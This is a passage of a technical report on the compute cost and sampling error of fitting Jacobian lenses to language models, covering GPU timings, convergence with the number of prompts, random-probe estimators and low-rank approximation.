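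Using the parameter count instead gives the right total. About 52 million of the model's 355 million parameters are in the token embedding table, which a backward pass from the final residual stream doesn't use. The 302 million parameters in the layers give 7.9 × 10¹⁶ operations, compared with 9.3 × 10¹⁶ for all 355 million. Attention's comparisons between positions add about 4% at this prompt length, for a total of 8.2 × 10¹⁶.

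At 22.4 seconds per prompt, the GPU performed about 3.7 trillion operations per second, which the engineer puts at 12% of what the chip can do. A backward pass took 1.3 times as long as a forward pass, despite needing slightly fewer operations, because the GPU's routines for backward passes are less efficient.

### Several directions in one pass

Running one output direction at a time would have used the chip even less efficiently. A GPU reads every weight from memory in each pass, whether the pass handles one prompt or eight, and it multiplies large matrices faster per operation than small ones.

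Batching takes advantage of this by running one backward pass through several copies of the prompt, each with a different one-hot output direction. With eight copies, each pass returns eight rows of the Jacobian, so GPT-2 Medium needs 128 batched passes per prompt instead of 1,024 single ones. Each batched pass processes eight times as many tokens, so the total number of operations stays the same.

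Memory limits the number of copies. The engineer found that eight copies worked best on the L4. *DAPO Math Jacobian matrices*, a set of fitting scripts for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, also starts with eight and recommends more only if GPU memory permits. Longer prompts also take more memory. Eight copies of a 1,024-token sequence contain as many tokens as 64 copies of a 128-token prompt.

### Inkling on sixteen GPUs

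*Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)*, a model card on Hugging Face, describes a much larger fit. Inkling has 66 layers and a d_model of 6,144. The card lists about 950 billion parameters, while Thinking Machines, which developed Inkling, lists 975 billion.

Inkling uses only 41 billion of those parameters to process each token because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers have 256 separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and send each token to six of them. Two more experts process every token. P is therefore 41 billion when estimating the compute needed for a backward pass. Raschka calculates in *inkling architecture benchmark notes* that this is about 4.2% of the total parameters.

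The fit used 250 prompts of 128 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and produced a matrix for each of the 65 layers below the last. It processed 64 output directions at a time, so each prompt needed 96 batched passes. Each prompt took about 526 seconds on a machine with eight H200 GPUs.

Two such machines, with 16 GPUs in total, processed 125 prompts each in 18.6 hours, or about 298 GPU-hours. Multiplying the time per prompt by the number of prompts gives 292 GPU-hours, and the difference may be time spent loading and saving. At the same rate, 1,000 prompts would take nearly 1,200 GPU-hours.

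Splitting the prompts between machines shortens the wait but not the GPU-hours. It also introduces no approximation, because each machine's result is an average, and the two combine as

J = (n₀J₀ + n₁J₁) / (n₀ + n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of prompts. *jacobian-lens*, Anthropic's reference code, includes a function for this.

By the formula, each Inkling prompt takes about 6.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, almost 800 times as many as a GPT-2 Medium prompt. Inkling has about 2,700 times as many parameters in total, but the operation count depends on the number of parameters active per token, multiplied by d_model.

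Each H200 performed only about 15 trillion operations per second, far below the 400 trillion assumed in the Llama example. One likely reason is that the GPU has to read each expert's weights to process only a few tokens from a prompt. A 128-token prompt produces 768 expert assignments in each mixture-of-experts layer, an average of three tokens for each of the 256 experts. The 64 copies of the prompt are identical and use the same experts, which raises the average to 192, so batching matters even more here than in an ordinary model. The fit also kept the weights in a 4-bit format and converted them during each pass, which adds work that the formula leaves out.

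The residual stream for 64 copies across all 66 layers takes 6.6 gigabytes of memory as 16-bit numbers, and the values inside the layers take more. The finished lens takes 9.8 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers.

Two other fits fall between these in size. *The Jacobian lens*, a page in an online tutorial, uses a lens for Qwen3.5-0.8B that was fitted on a laptop. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* describes a fit on four machines with four GH200 GPUs each.

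| Model | Prompts | Hardware | Running time | GPU time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 100 | one L4 | 40 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 100 | one laptop | about 11 hours | about 6.6 minutes |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,000 | 16 GH200s | 1 hour 14 minutes | 71 seconds |
| Inkling | 250 | 16 H200s | 18.6 hours | 71 minutes |

These times depend on the set-up as well as the model. The Qwen3-8B fit split one copy of the model across a machine's four GPUs, which usually work in turn because each has to wait for the layers on the others. An 8-billion-parameter model fits on one GPU, so giving each GPU its own copy and its own prompts, as the *DAPO Math* scripts do, would probably have used fewer GPU-hours. Inkling's weights take almost 500 gigabytes even at 4 bits each, so a copy of it doesn't fit on one GPU.

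### Choosing layers

One backward pass gives the gradients at every layer it goes through, so skipping middle layers saves storage but almost no compute. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* includes full Jacobians for 16 of the final model's 32 layers, which halves the space they take.

Dropping the earliest layers does save compute. On GPT-2 Medium, the engineer measured about 5 milliseconds per batched pass, plus 9 milliseconds for each layer it goes through:

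| Earliest layer | Layers to go through | Time per pass | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 185 ms | 23.7 s |
| 12 | 12 | 113 ms | 14.5 s |
| 20 | 4 | 41 ms | 5.2 s |

The last column is the time per pass multiplied by 128 passes. The figure for layer 4 is close to the measured 22 to 24 seconds per prompt, but the same calculation gives 28 seconds for a fit that goes all the way back, so the coefficients are only approximate.

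The Qwen3-8B fit kept nine of the model's 36 layers, starting at layer 9. Each pass went through 26 layers instead of the 35 that a full fit requires, which saved about a quarter of the compute. The resulting lens takes about a quarter of the storage of a full one.

The early layers are a good place to reduce computation. They take the most compute and the most prompts to fit, and their readouts were mostly uninterpretable in Anthropic's tests.

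### How the error falls with more prompts

A Jacobian averaged over n prompts differs from the true average over all the text that the prompts represent. The relative Frobenius error measures this difference. It is the square root of the summed squared errors in the matrix entries, divided by the Frobenius norm of the true average.

If J* is the true average and σ is the typical distance of a single prompt's Jacobian from it, then for independently chosen prompts

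relative error ≈ σ / (‖J*‖ · √n) = c / √n

The constant c measures how much the Jacobians vary between prompts, relative to the size of their average. If c is 1, the error is about 32% with 10 prompts, 10% with 100 and 3% with 1,000. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by a factor of about 3.2.

In the engineer's measurements on GPT-2 Medium, the error also fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of prompts. With the same number of prompts, layer 4 had about four times the error of layer 20, so it needs about sixteen times as many prompts to reach the same error.

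Each prompt also takes about 4.5 times as long at layer 4 as at layer 20, according to the table, so fitting layer 4 to the same accuracy takes about 70 times as much GPU time. If 100 prompts were enough for layer 20, fitting it would take about nine minutes. Layer 4 would require 1,600 prompts and more than ten hours.

The law assumes independent prompts, so several passages from one article probably help less than the same number from different articles. For the same reason, eight separate 128-token prompts are probably more informative than one 1,024-token prompt, and they take no more operations.

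### How many prompts are enough

The law doesn't determine what error is acceptable. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers addressed this by testing the lens on the tasks it is used for. They fitted lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 1 to 1,000 prompts, then repeated their tests of recovering concepts and removing directions with each lens. With 10 prompts, the J-lens already beat the logit lens and the tuned lens, and more prompts improved it modestly.

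For this reason, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which replicates the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, says the J-lens takes fairly little compute. The *jacobian-lens* code gives a more conservative figure, describing about 100 prompts as usable. The difference matters for a large model like Inkling, where 10 prompts would take about 12 GPU-hours at the measured rate and 100 prompts about 117.

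Finding the right token can take much less accuracy than estimating every matrix entry well. If the correct token scores 9 and the next-highest token scores 5, an error of 1 in each score leaves the order unchanged. The recovery test also counts a concept as recovered if it appears at any layer, so it is a weak check on the early layers, where the sampling error is largest. Ten prompts may therefore be too few for comparing small differences between two lenses or for reading layer 4.

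Researchers can estimate the sampling error in the matrix itself, without knowing the true matrix J*, by comparing lenses fitted on two halves of the data. If lenses A and B come from separate sets of prompts, then J_A = J* + E_A and J_B = J* + E_B, where E_A and E_B are their sampling errors. Subtracting one from the other cancels J* and leaves E_A − E_B. If the halves are the same size and their errors are independent, the error of the merged lens is about half the distance between A and B.

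Comparing the halves also can't detect problems they share. If both come from Wikipedia, the comparison won't show whether Wikipedia differs from the text the researcher cares about. It also won't expose a mistake in the code or a flaw in the linear approximation.

On GPT-2 Medium, the engineer found that the error had fallen below the difference between two halves by 100 prompts, and took this as agreement with Anthropic that the lens saturates around there. Under the 1/√n law, however, the matrix keeps getting more accurate after 100 prompts, although the improvement may be too small to matter for the readout.

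Matrices for the same layer in the two halves of the Inkling fit had a median similarity of 0.997, out of a maximum of 1, measured by centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA compares the pattern of similarities within one set of vectors with the pattern within another. A value this high makes it unlikely that 125 prompts gave mostly noise.

The median CKA score doesn't imply a relative error of 0.3%, because CKA ignores rotation. If one lens rotated every vector by 90 degrees relative to the other, the score could still be 1, although the two lenses would give different tokens. Halves of the same fit are unlikely to differ in this way. But CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most, so it can hide errors in weaker directions. And because the score is a median over 65 layers, as many as 32 of them could have lower scores, possibly including the early layers.

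Some researchers instead track the running average and stop when it settles. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) used this check on lenses fitted with 1,000 WikiText-103 prompts. By the end of fitting, the relative shift of the running average was at most 0.016 for Huginn, a model that reuses the same layers several times, and about 0.005 for a lens on a Qwen model.

The average can shift by much less than its error, so a small shift is hard to interpret without knowing how many added prompts caused it. The nth prompt moves the average by 1/n of the prompt's distance from it, or about σ/n, while the error of the average is about σ/√n. With 1,000 prompts, the error is therefore about 32 times the shift from the last prompt. If the 0.005 is the effect of one added prompt, the relative error is about 16%. If it is the effect of the last 100 prompts together, the relative error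 is about 1.5%.

The simplest check is to try the lens on a prompt with a known answer. The Qwen3-8B fit included a pilot with 100 prompts, which was tested on "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". Words for Italy appeared at layers 18 to 26, and words for the euro at layer 27. This shows that the pilot lens had picked up real information, but one success isn't enough to estimate how often it would fail.

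### Errors that more prompts cannot remove

A lens fitted on infinitely many prompts would still be imperfect, because it would use the same matrix for every context and treat the model as linear.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), Ostrow, Qian and colleagues argue that an average Jacobian need not behave like any of the Jacobians it averages. They write the length of the averaged response to a direction as the product of three factors: the average size of the response, its consistency across later token positions, and its consistency across contexts. If a direction raises some output by 3 units in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its average effect is zero even though it has a strong effect in every context. Averaging over more prompts only brings the estimate closer to zero.

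In *Lexical Reference Frames*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) calculated how much this limits any lens with one direction per token and layer. In each context, they took the direction that raises a given token's logit fastest at the current position. They then measured κ, the average cosine similarity between that token's directions in different contexts. No fixed direction can have an average cosine similarity above √κ with these directions.

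The average cosine between a fixed unit vector r and the context-specific unit vectors is the inner product of r with their mean. That product is largest when r points along the mean, when it equals the mean's length. The squared length of the mean is the average inner product over all pairs, which approaches κ as the number of contexts grows.

For example, if half the contexts have the direction (1, 0) and half have (0, 1), two randomly chosen contexts have an average cosine of 0.5. The best single direction lies halfway between the two and has a cosine of √0.5, or about 0.71, with each.

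Halfway through the models, the limit was 0.30 for SmolLM3-3B and 0.35 for OLMo3-7B. At that depth in OLMo3-7B, the J-lens directions were on average 77 degrees from the context-specific ones, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.22. Gu and colleagues fitted that lens on 100 prompts, so sampling error could explain some of the gap between 0.22 and 0.35, but more prompts could not raise the cosine above 0.35.

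This comparison is somewhat unfair to the J-lens because it counts only the effect on the next token, while the J-lens also averages over later positions. Still, it shows that a lens with a tiny sampling error can point far from the direction that matters in a particular context.

In a second test, Gu and colleagues used no averaging. For each activation, they computed the exact gradient of a token's logit in that context and multiplied it by the activation. The product's correlation with the actual logit was only 0.10 in SmolLM3-3B and 0.02 in OLMo3-7B, with each logit measured relative to the vocabulary average. A gradient gives a function's slope at a point, and multiplying that slope by the input can give a poor estimate of the function's value. For f(h) = h² at h = 3, the slope times h is 18, but the function's value is 9.

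These correlations probably exaggerate the problem for the J-lens. The gradients go through the final normalisation, which removes differences in a vector's length. Lengthening an activation close to the output therefore barely changes the logits, so the product of the gradient and the activation is near zero whatever the logit is. The J-lens avoids this by multiplying first and normalising afterwards.

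In the GPT-2 Medium fit, the raw J-lens agreed with the model's next-token predictions less than the logit lens did. The strongest directions of the fitted matrix J had about ten times the gain of the path that carries an activation through the layers unchanged, and they favoured punctuation and grammatical words. As a possible remedy, the engineer replaced J with J + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is a number the user chooses. Agreement improved at every layer, and at layer 12 the score was 0.294, compared with 0.275 for the logit lens.

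As a two-dimensional example, suppose J multiplies the first coordinate, punctuation, by 10 and leaves the second, content, unchanged. An activation of (1, 3) has more content than punctuation, but J maps it to (10, 3), where punctuation dominates. With λ = 10, the result is (20, 33), and content dominates again.

As λ grows, J + λI approaches a multiple of the identity. The final normalisation removes the multiple, so the readout approaches the logit lens. Some improvement was therefore likely on a measure where the logit lens already did better. The result at layer 12 is more informative. The mixture beat the logit lens there, so the Jacobian must have contributed something useful.

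The engineer attributes the problem to how the matrix weights its directions, which more prompts would not fix if the true average has the same strong directions. But adding the identity also dilutes sampling noise, so the improvement doesn't show which of the two caused the problem. If the best λ stayed the same after refitting with many more prompts, sampling noise could not be the main cause.

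The result also covers only one small model and one measure, and parts of it rest on as few as 32 samples. The J-lens is not meant to predict the next token, so choosing λ to improve that prediction could make intermediate concepts harder to find.

Other results on small models disagree. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the J-lens ranked tokens better than the logit lens at only one of 23 layers in GPT-2 Medium, and only marginally, although common tokens do well on that measure regardless of what the lens extracts. But on Qwen3.5-0.8B, the lens in *The Jacobian lens* beat the logit lens on all six of Anthropic's sets of prompts with hidden intermediate concepts. On multi-step facts it scored 0.530 and the logit lens scored 0.262, though both scored close to zero on poetry. That lens used only 100 prompts, so the poor results on GPT-2 Medium are probably due more to the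 model or the measure than to too few prompts.

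## Random directions instead of every direction

Researchers can use random probes to fit a J-lens without running a backward pass for every coordinate of the final residual stream. Each probe is a random output direction that mixes all the coordinates, and the results from many probes average to the full Jacobian.

However, the average converges slowly. For the same number of backward passes, random probes estimate the J-lens matrix less accurately than one-hot directions. They work much better for comparing two models, or for finding which activation directions matter most, without rebuilding the matrix. The error formulas below were derived for this report, except those credited to a source.

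### The estimator

Let J be a d × d Jacobian, and let u be a random output direction whose coordinates are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, so that E[uuᵀ] = I. The coordinates can be Gaussian, or they can be +1 or −1 with equal probability, in which case u is called a Rademacher probe.

One backward pass from u gives g = Jᵀu. Multiplying every coordinate of u by every coordinate of g produces a d × d matrix, the outer product ugᵀ. Because gᵀ = uᵀJ,

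E[ugᵀ] = E[uuᵀ] J = J

so the average of ugᵀ over many probes approaches J. Averaging guᵀ instead gives the transpose, Jᵀ.

Take a Jacobian with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), and use random signs:

| Probe u | g = Jᵀu | Rows of ugᵀ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) and (3, 3) |
| (1, −1) | (3, −1) | (3, −1) and (−3, 1) |

Neither estimate is close to J, but their average, with rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), equals J. The other two sign patterns, (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), give the same two matrices because u and g both change sign.

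Two one-hot directions would also have given J in two passes. With 4,096 coordinates there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ sign patterns, so a researcher can use only a tiny sample of them, and the errors no longer cancel exactly.

### The error for a single Jacobian

The error of one estimate is (uuᵀ − I)J. For a Gaussian probe,

E[(uuᵀ − I)²] = E[‖u‖² uuᵀ] − I = (d + 2)I − I = (d + 1)I

The expected squared error is therefore d + 1 times the squared Frobenius norm of J. Averaging over K independent probes divides it by K:

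(relative Frobenius error)² = (d + 1) / K

For random signs, ‖u‖² is always d, so the numerator is d − 1. In the two-dimensional example, the formula therefore gives a relative error of 1 for a single probe. This matches the table, where each estimate's squared errors add up to 14, as do the squared entries of J.

With 32 Gaussian probes and d = 4,096, the squared relative error is 128, so the error is about 11 times as large as the matrix. A matrix of zeros would be a better estimate, since its relative error is 1. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 410,000 probes, whereas 4,096 one-hot directions recover the matrix exactly.

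Averaging is part of the problem. Random probes overlap, so they measure some output directions several times and others hardly at all. With 4,096 probes, a researcher could instead treat the results as linear equations and solve for J exactly, apart from rounding error. But this takes as many passes as the one-hot method, and with fewer probes the equations don't determine the whole matrix. With 32 probes, they determine J in only 32 of the 4,096 output dimensions, which on average contain less than 1% of J's squared norm.

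### Comparing checkpoints along fixed probes

Two Jacobians can be compared using their products with the same random directions, without computing either matrix in full. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* compares 24 checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model from its three stages of training. For each checkpoint, the author computed Jᵀv at layer 20 for the same 32 random directions v, so differences between checkpoints can't come from the choice of directions.

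With 25 documents per checkpoint, this takes 800 backward passes instead of 102,400. The results take up about half a megabyte per checkpoint, compared with 67 megabytes for a full matrix.

Each Jᵀv is an exact product with the fitted average, so it contains no probe noise. The only sampling error comes from using a limited number of documents. However, 32 random directions are poor at detecting a change confined to a few outputs, because a random direction has only a small component along any particular output and the products would barely change.

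Comparing two checkpoints by the cosine similarity of their results for the same probe turned out to be misleading. A randomly initialised model, which had learned nothing, scored 0.509 against the fully trained one.

The score is high because the layers only add to the residual stream, so Jᵀv contains a copy of v:

Jᵀv = v + (J − I)ᵀv

Suppose v is (1, 0, 0), one model's layers add (0, 1, 0) and the other's add (0, 0, 1). The results are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.5 even though the layers added completely different vectors. Subtracting v from both results leaves two vectors at right angles. For Olmo, this subtraction lowered the random model's score to 0.008, and the checkpoints grew steadily more similar to the final model over training.

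The author also compared two estimates for the same checkpoint, each made from a separate set of 25 documents, and found a cosine similarity of 0.9870. Estimates for two checkpoints 1,814 steps apart, late in training, had a cosine similarity of 0.9735. The first figure serves as a noise floor, since a checkpoint can't be expected to match another one better than it matches itself. The author doesn't specify whether these cosines were computed before or after the subtraction. If they were computed before it, the shared copy of v would raise them.

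The noise floor also gives a rough value for c in the rule that relative error is about c/√n for n prompts. Two estimates with independent errors of relative size r have a cosine of about 1/(1 + r²), so a cosine of 0.987 corresponds to an error of about 11.5%. With 25 documents, c is about 0.57 and c² is about 0.33. The random probes sample the error of the whole matrix evenly. If the author had already subtracted the probes, c for the full matrix would be somewhat lower.

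### The same number of passes, spread over prompts

The J-lens averages over prompts, which also reduces the noise from random probes. A few probes per prompt might therefore be enough if there are many prompts. A fair test would give each method the same total number of backward passes, B.

A full sweep of one-hot directions takes d passes per prompt, so it covers B/d prompts. Its squared relative error is

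c²d / B

With one random probe per prompt, the same number of passes covers B prompts. The outer product for a prompt with Jacobian J_p has an expected squared norm of (d + 2)‖J_p‖², and the average of ‖J_p‖² is 1 + c² times the squared norm of the true average. The squared relative error is therefore

[(d + 2)(1 + c²) − 1] / B ≈ (1 + c²)d / B

The full sweep has the smaller error for every value of c. When c is 3, which means Jacobians vary enormously between prompts, random probes have only about 11% more squared error than the full sweep. They have twice as much when c is 1, and about four times as much at the Olmo value of 0.57. If every prompt had the same Jacobian, a full sweep of a single prompt would give the exact answer, but random probes would still be noisy.

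This comparison also slightly favors the probes because it leaves out forward passes. With one probe per prompt, every backward pass needs its own forward pass, which roughly doubles the compute. With 32 probes per prompt, the forward passes add only about 3%.

Using K independent Gaussian probes per prompt gives a squared error of

[Kc² + (d + 1)(1 + c²)] / B

so, for a fixed B, it is best to use few probes on each prompt and as many prompts as possible. The opposite is true if the K directions for a prompt are at right angles to each other. The squared error is then [d(1 + c²) − K]/B, which falls as K rises and reaches the full sweep's c²d/B when K equals d. Directions at right angles never measure the same thing twice.

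Spreading the passes over many prompts does not by itself increase the error. A researcher could use a single one-hot direction on each prompt and cycle through the coordinates, so that each row of the matrix is an average over B/d prompts. The squared error would be c²d/B, the same as for the full sweep. Random probes have extra error because they cover the directions unevenly.

Afterwards, least squares can remove most of the error from using random directions. The program finds the matrix that best fits all the equations gᵀ = uᵀJ, instead of averaging the outer products. Once B is well above d, the squared error is about c²d/(B − d), close to the full sweep's. The program must also accumulate one more d × d matrix, the sum of uuᵀ, which is the same for every layer.

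### Two lenses fitted with 32 projections

*jspace-lenses*, an open replication on Hugging Face, provides J-lenses fitted with random probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both fits used 1,000 prompts and 32 projections. The method's name in the model cards is "fused Hutchinson VJP estimator", after Michael Hutchinson, who published a random-probe method for a related problem in 1989.

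If each prompt gets 32 probes, the Llama fit takes 32,000 backward passes, 128 times fewer than a full sweep of the same prompts. The cards don't specify whether the program draws new probes for each prompt. If it reuses the same 32, the averaged matrix would have a rank of at most 32, and its relative error would still be about 11. Anyone can check whether the probes were reused by computing the rank of the published matrices.

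Assuming new probes for each prompt, the formulas give these relative errors for Llama:

| Method, with 32,000 passes | Identical prompts (c² = 0) | c² = 0.33 | c² = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 random probes on each of 1,000 prompts, averaged | 36% | 41% | 51% |
| The same probes, solved by least squares | 0% | 22% | 38% |
| Full sweep of about 8 prompts | 0% | 21% | 36% |

The 0.33 comes from one layer of Olmo, so it is only a rough guide to Llama. Still, sweeping eight prompts is a serious alternative to the random fit, because ten prompts were enough to beat the other lenses in Anthropic's tests.

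A relative error of 41% affects token readouts less than it might seem to, because the noise spreads over all 4,096 output directions and any one token picks up only a small part of it. Let y be Jh, the translated activation, and let w be a token's unembedding vector. The token's score is then wᵀy. For a fixed J, the probe noise in this score has a standard deviation of about ‖w‖‖y‖/√B, which does not depend on the dimension d.

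With 32,000 probes, the noise in a token's score has a standard deviation of about 0.6% of the highest score possible for a vector of that length. Among 128,256 tokens, the largest gain from chance would be about 2.4%. A token whose vector has a cosine of 0.1 with y would score about 10%, well above that. With 32 probes in total, the standard deviation would be 18%, and chance could put many wrong tokens at the top.

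A sweep over eight prompts has a smaller overall error than the random fit, but its error may distort readouts more because it comes from the peculiarities of eight texts, which could favour particular words. The random fit covers 1,000 texts, and most of its error doesn't favour any particular words. The Frobenius error therefore doesn't determine which lens gives better readouts. A test on prompts with known intermediate concepts would determine this, but the cards include neither such a test nor any estimate of the error.

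### A new probe at every position

So far, each pass has used the same probe at every target position. A pass can instead use a separate random probe u_t for each target t. The gradient at source s then mixes the effects on all later targets, each with its own random weights. Multiplying this gradient by u_t recovers the effect on target t on average, because the other targets' weights are unrelated to u_t and their contributions average to zero.

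In the earlier three-token example, the first token's effects on the three targets were 1.0, 0.5 and −0.3. Suppose the researcher wants the effect on target 2. Keep the sign there at +1 and let the signs at the other two targets vary:

| Signs at targets 1, 2 and 3 | Value from the pass |
|---|---|
| +, +, + | 1.2 |
| +, +, − | 1.8 |
| −, +, + | −0.8 |
| −, +, − | −0.2 |

The average is 0.5, the correct effect on target 2. When the sign at target 2 is minus, multiplying by that sign gives the same four values.

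A single pass thus gives an unbiased estimate for each of the 8,256 pairs in a 128-token prompt, which a pass with a shared probe can't do. Each estimate is extremely noisy, though, because the effects on all the other targets interfere with it.

The J-lens needs only the sum over targets, averaged over sources. Consider first a single source with m targets and Jacobians J₁ to J_m. The expected squared errors from one pass are

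shared probe: d‖ΣJ_t‖² + ‖ΣJ_t‖²

separate probes: d·m·Σ‖J_t‖² + ‖ΣJ_t‖²

For m Jacobians J_t, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ‖ΣJ_t‖² ≤ m·Σ‖J_t‖², so separate probes are never better for one source. The two sides are equal only if all the Jacobians are the same.

Separate probes can still help when the program averages over sources. With a shared probe, every source position reports on the same random direction, so 128 positions supply only one sample of the output directions. With separate probes, they report on different mixtures, and some of the noise averages out. Whether this makes up for the interference depends on how the Jacobians vary between pairs. For a 128-token prompt and a large d:

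| Jacobians in the prompt | Squared error with separate probes, relative to a shared one |
|---|---|
| The same for every causal pair | 0.67 |
| The same for each position's effect on itself, zero for all other pairs | 0.50 |
| As in the row above, with the program using only those pairs | 0.008 |
| Equal in size but unrelated for every pair | 86 |

In the third case, one pass gives 128 independent samples, and the squared error falls by a factor of 128. In the second case, the program loses most of this gain because it adds up later targets that contribute only noise.

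A real model lies between these cases. Shafran and Geva found that effects weaken with distance, which favours separate probes over a short range of targets. But Jacobians also vary between positions, and the last row shows how much error that can add. Choosing safely would require a pilot run that measures both errors. Separate probes also don't reduce the variation between texts, because positions in the same prompt share a context.

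### Norms and second moments

Probes are much more efficient for estimating how strongly the output responds than for identifying which outputs respond. In the first example, the two probes gave gradients of (3, 3) and (3, −1), whose squared lengths are 18 and 10. Their average is 14, the squared Frobenius norm of J. Each probe's estimate of the squared norm is off by about 29%, compared with 100% for its estimate of the matrix.

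*ROAD* (2026), which concerns the training of one-step generators, uses random signs in this way to estimate the squared norm of a Jacobian for each image. *Predictive Geometry of Hidden Trajectories in Transformers* (2026) uses them to estimate the effective rank of a symmetric matrix A:

r = (tr A)² / tr(A²)

If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, r is 10. Both traces can be estimated from the same product Aξ, where ξ is a random probe, so each probe requires only one product.

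Researchers can also estimate a whole matrix of squared responses. Multiplying g by itself instead of by u gives

E[ggᵀ] = Jᵀ E[uuᵀ] J = JᵀJ

When an activation moves by v, the first-order change in the output is Jv, whose squared length is vᵀJᵀJv. The output is therefore most sensitive to changes along the eigenvectors of JᵀJ with the largest eigenvalues.

*Q-WAM* (Akbari, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) applies this to models that control robots. Storing weights and activations as 4-bit numbers saves memory, but rounding an activation changes the robot's movements. The method finds the 32 directions in each layer where rounding does the most damage and keeps those in 16 bits.

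The output for the main benchmark has 448 coordinates, so computing an exact matrix takes 448 backward passes per input. Using 12 Gaussian probes instead takes 12 passes, about 37 times fewer. For 10,919 inputs, this came to about 131,000 passes instead of 4.9 million. Each pass goes back through every denoising step of the action.

The reason so few probes can work is that the error depends on the effective rank of JᵀJ and not on d. For a fixed Jacobian and K Gaussian probes, the squared relative error of the estimated JᵀJ is (r + 1)/K. The relative error of the squared norm, by a formula that Akbari and colleagues give for the trace, is √(2/(Kr)). The table compares the three for K = 32, d = 4,096 and an effective rank of 10:

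| Quantity | Relative error with 32 probes |
|---|---|
| J | 1,130% |
| JᵀJ | 59% |
| Squared Frobenius norm of J | 8% |

In the robot models, the eigenvalues fall by orders of magnitude within a few dozen directions, so the effective rank is low. Even if it were as high as 100, 131,000 probes on a fixed Jacobian would give an error of about 3%.

Akbari and colleagues argue for spreading the passes over many inputs because the matrix they want is an average over inputs, and measuring one input more precisely would add little to the precision of that average. They also prefer Gaussian probes to random signs. Signs give a less noisy estimate of the trace, but their accuracy depends on the choice of coordinate axes. For a diagonal Jacobian, a single sign probe gives the exact norm because every squared sign is 1, but after a rotation of the same matrix it would generally give a noisy one. Gaussian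 probes work equally well in any rotated set of axes, which suits a search for eigenvectors.

Akbari and colleagues tested the estimated matrix by rounding one layer at a time in a model called Fast-WAM and measuring the error in the action. This error had a correlation of 0.95 with the matrix's predictions, but only 0.04 with the size of the rounding error in the layer itself. In another model, they repeated the estimate with four different sets of calibration data. Any two of the resulting protected subspaces overlapped by 97–99%, compared with about 2% for two random subspaces.

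None of these tests compares the 12-probe estimate with the exact matrix, so they don't isolate the probe noise. *RB-LDC* (2026), which uses the same kind of estimate for the compressed codes of image generators, suggests comparing estimates from separate subsets of the probes as a simple check.

A second-moment matrix can't replace the J-lens, because flipping the sign of J or rotating the outputs leaves JᵀJ unchanged. The matrix therefore shows that a direction matters, but not which words that direction promotes.

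### Whether low rank could help

A small number of directions could still recover J itself if J had low rank. If only r of its singular values are above zero, the gradients from slightly more than r random probes span all the activation directions to which the output responds. The researcher finds a matrix Q whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same space, computes JQ with forward-mode products, and gets J = (JQ)Qᵀ. This standard technique is called the randomised range finder. If the remaining singular values are small but not zero, they determine the error.

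The method takes two sets of products, so it saves computation only if r is less than about half of d. When it is applied to an average over prompts, it must also use the same probes, and then the same Q, on every prompt.

The method would save nothing on GPT-2 Medium. The engineer who timed that fit found that capturing 90% of the matrix's variance (the sum of its squared singular values) takes between 562 and 858 of the 1,024 dimensions, depending on the layer. Even 562 dimensions would require 1,124 products across the two sets, more than the 1,024 passes of a full sweep. The result would still have a relative error of 32% because it leaves out 10% of the variance.

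Those numbers may overstate the Jacobian's complexity, however, because J contains the identity, which has full rank and equal singular values but doesn't need to be estimated. Suppose J = I + D, where D is symmetric, has the same Frobenius norm as I, and has 50 non-zero eigenvalues of equal size, half positive and half negative. Capturing 90% of the variance of J would take about 820 of 1,024 dimensions, within the range the engineer measured, even though D has a rank of only 50. The useful test is therefore the spectrum of J − I, which the GPT-2 figures don't include. Sampling noise from 100 prompts could also have raised the measured rank.

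Subtracting the identity helps ordinary random probes too, because their noise is proportional to the norm of the matrix they estimate. In the Olmo comparison, a cosine of 0.509 is what one would expect if the layers' contribution were about as long as the probe. In that case, estimating J − I and adding I back would roughly halve the probes' squared error.

The evidence from larger models covers single contexts. Ostrow and colleagues computed exact Jacobians for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-14B, from the middle of each model to the last block, one token ahead. They used eight positions in each of 96 prompts from 16 datasets, which gave 768 matrices per model. They then fitted power laws to the top 100 singular values.

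Whether 100 directions are enough depends on how quickly the remaining singular values fall. If the kth singular value is proportional to 1/k, the first 100 of 4,096 contain 99% of the variance. If it is proportional to 1/√k, they contain 58%. If it is proportional to the fourth root of 1/k, they contain only 15%. A spectrum that falls visibly over its first 100 values could therefore still have most of its variance in the thousands that follow.

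Averaging makes the problem harder. Ostrow and colleagues found that the singular values of the average Jacobian differ markedly from those of the individual Jacobians. They also give a theoretical example where every Jacobian has a steeply falling spectrum but the average has a flat one. In two dimensions, a matrix that keeps only the first coordinate and one that keeps only the second both have rank 1, but their average is half the identity matrix, which has rank 2. The J-lens therefore might not have low rank even if the Jacobian of every individual prompt does.

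Averaging low-rank approximations of each prompt's Jacobian is not a reliable way around this problem, because each approximation keeps the strongest directions in its own context, while the J-lens depends on effects that are consistent across contexts. Suppose a Jacobian multiplies the first coordinate by 10 in half of all contexts and by −10 in the other half, and always leaves the second coordinate unchanged. In the true average, the effects on the first coordinate cancel and the second coordinate is preserved. A rank-1 approximation for each prompt keeps only the first coordinate, so the average of the approximations is zero.

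## Computing only the output directions a question needs

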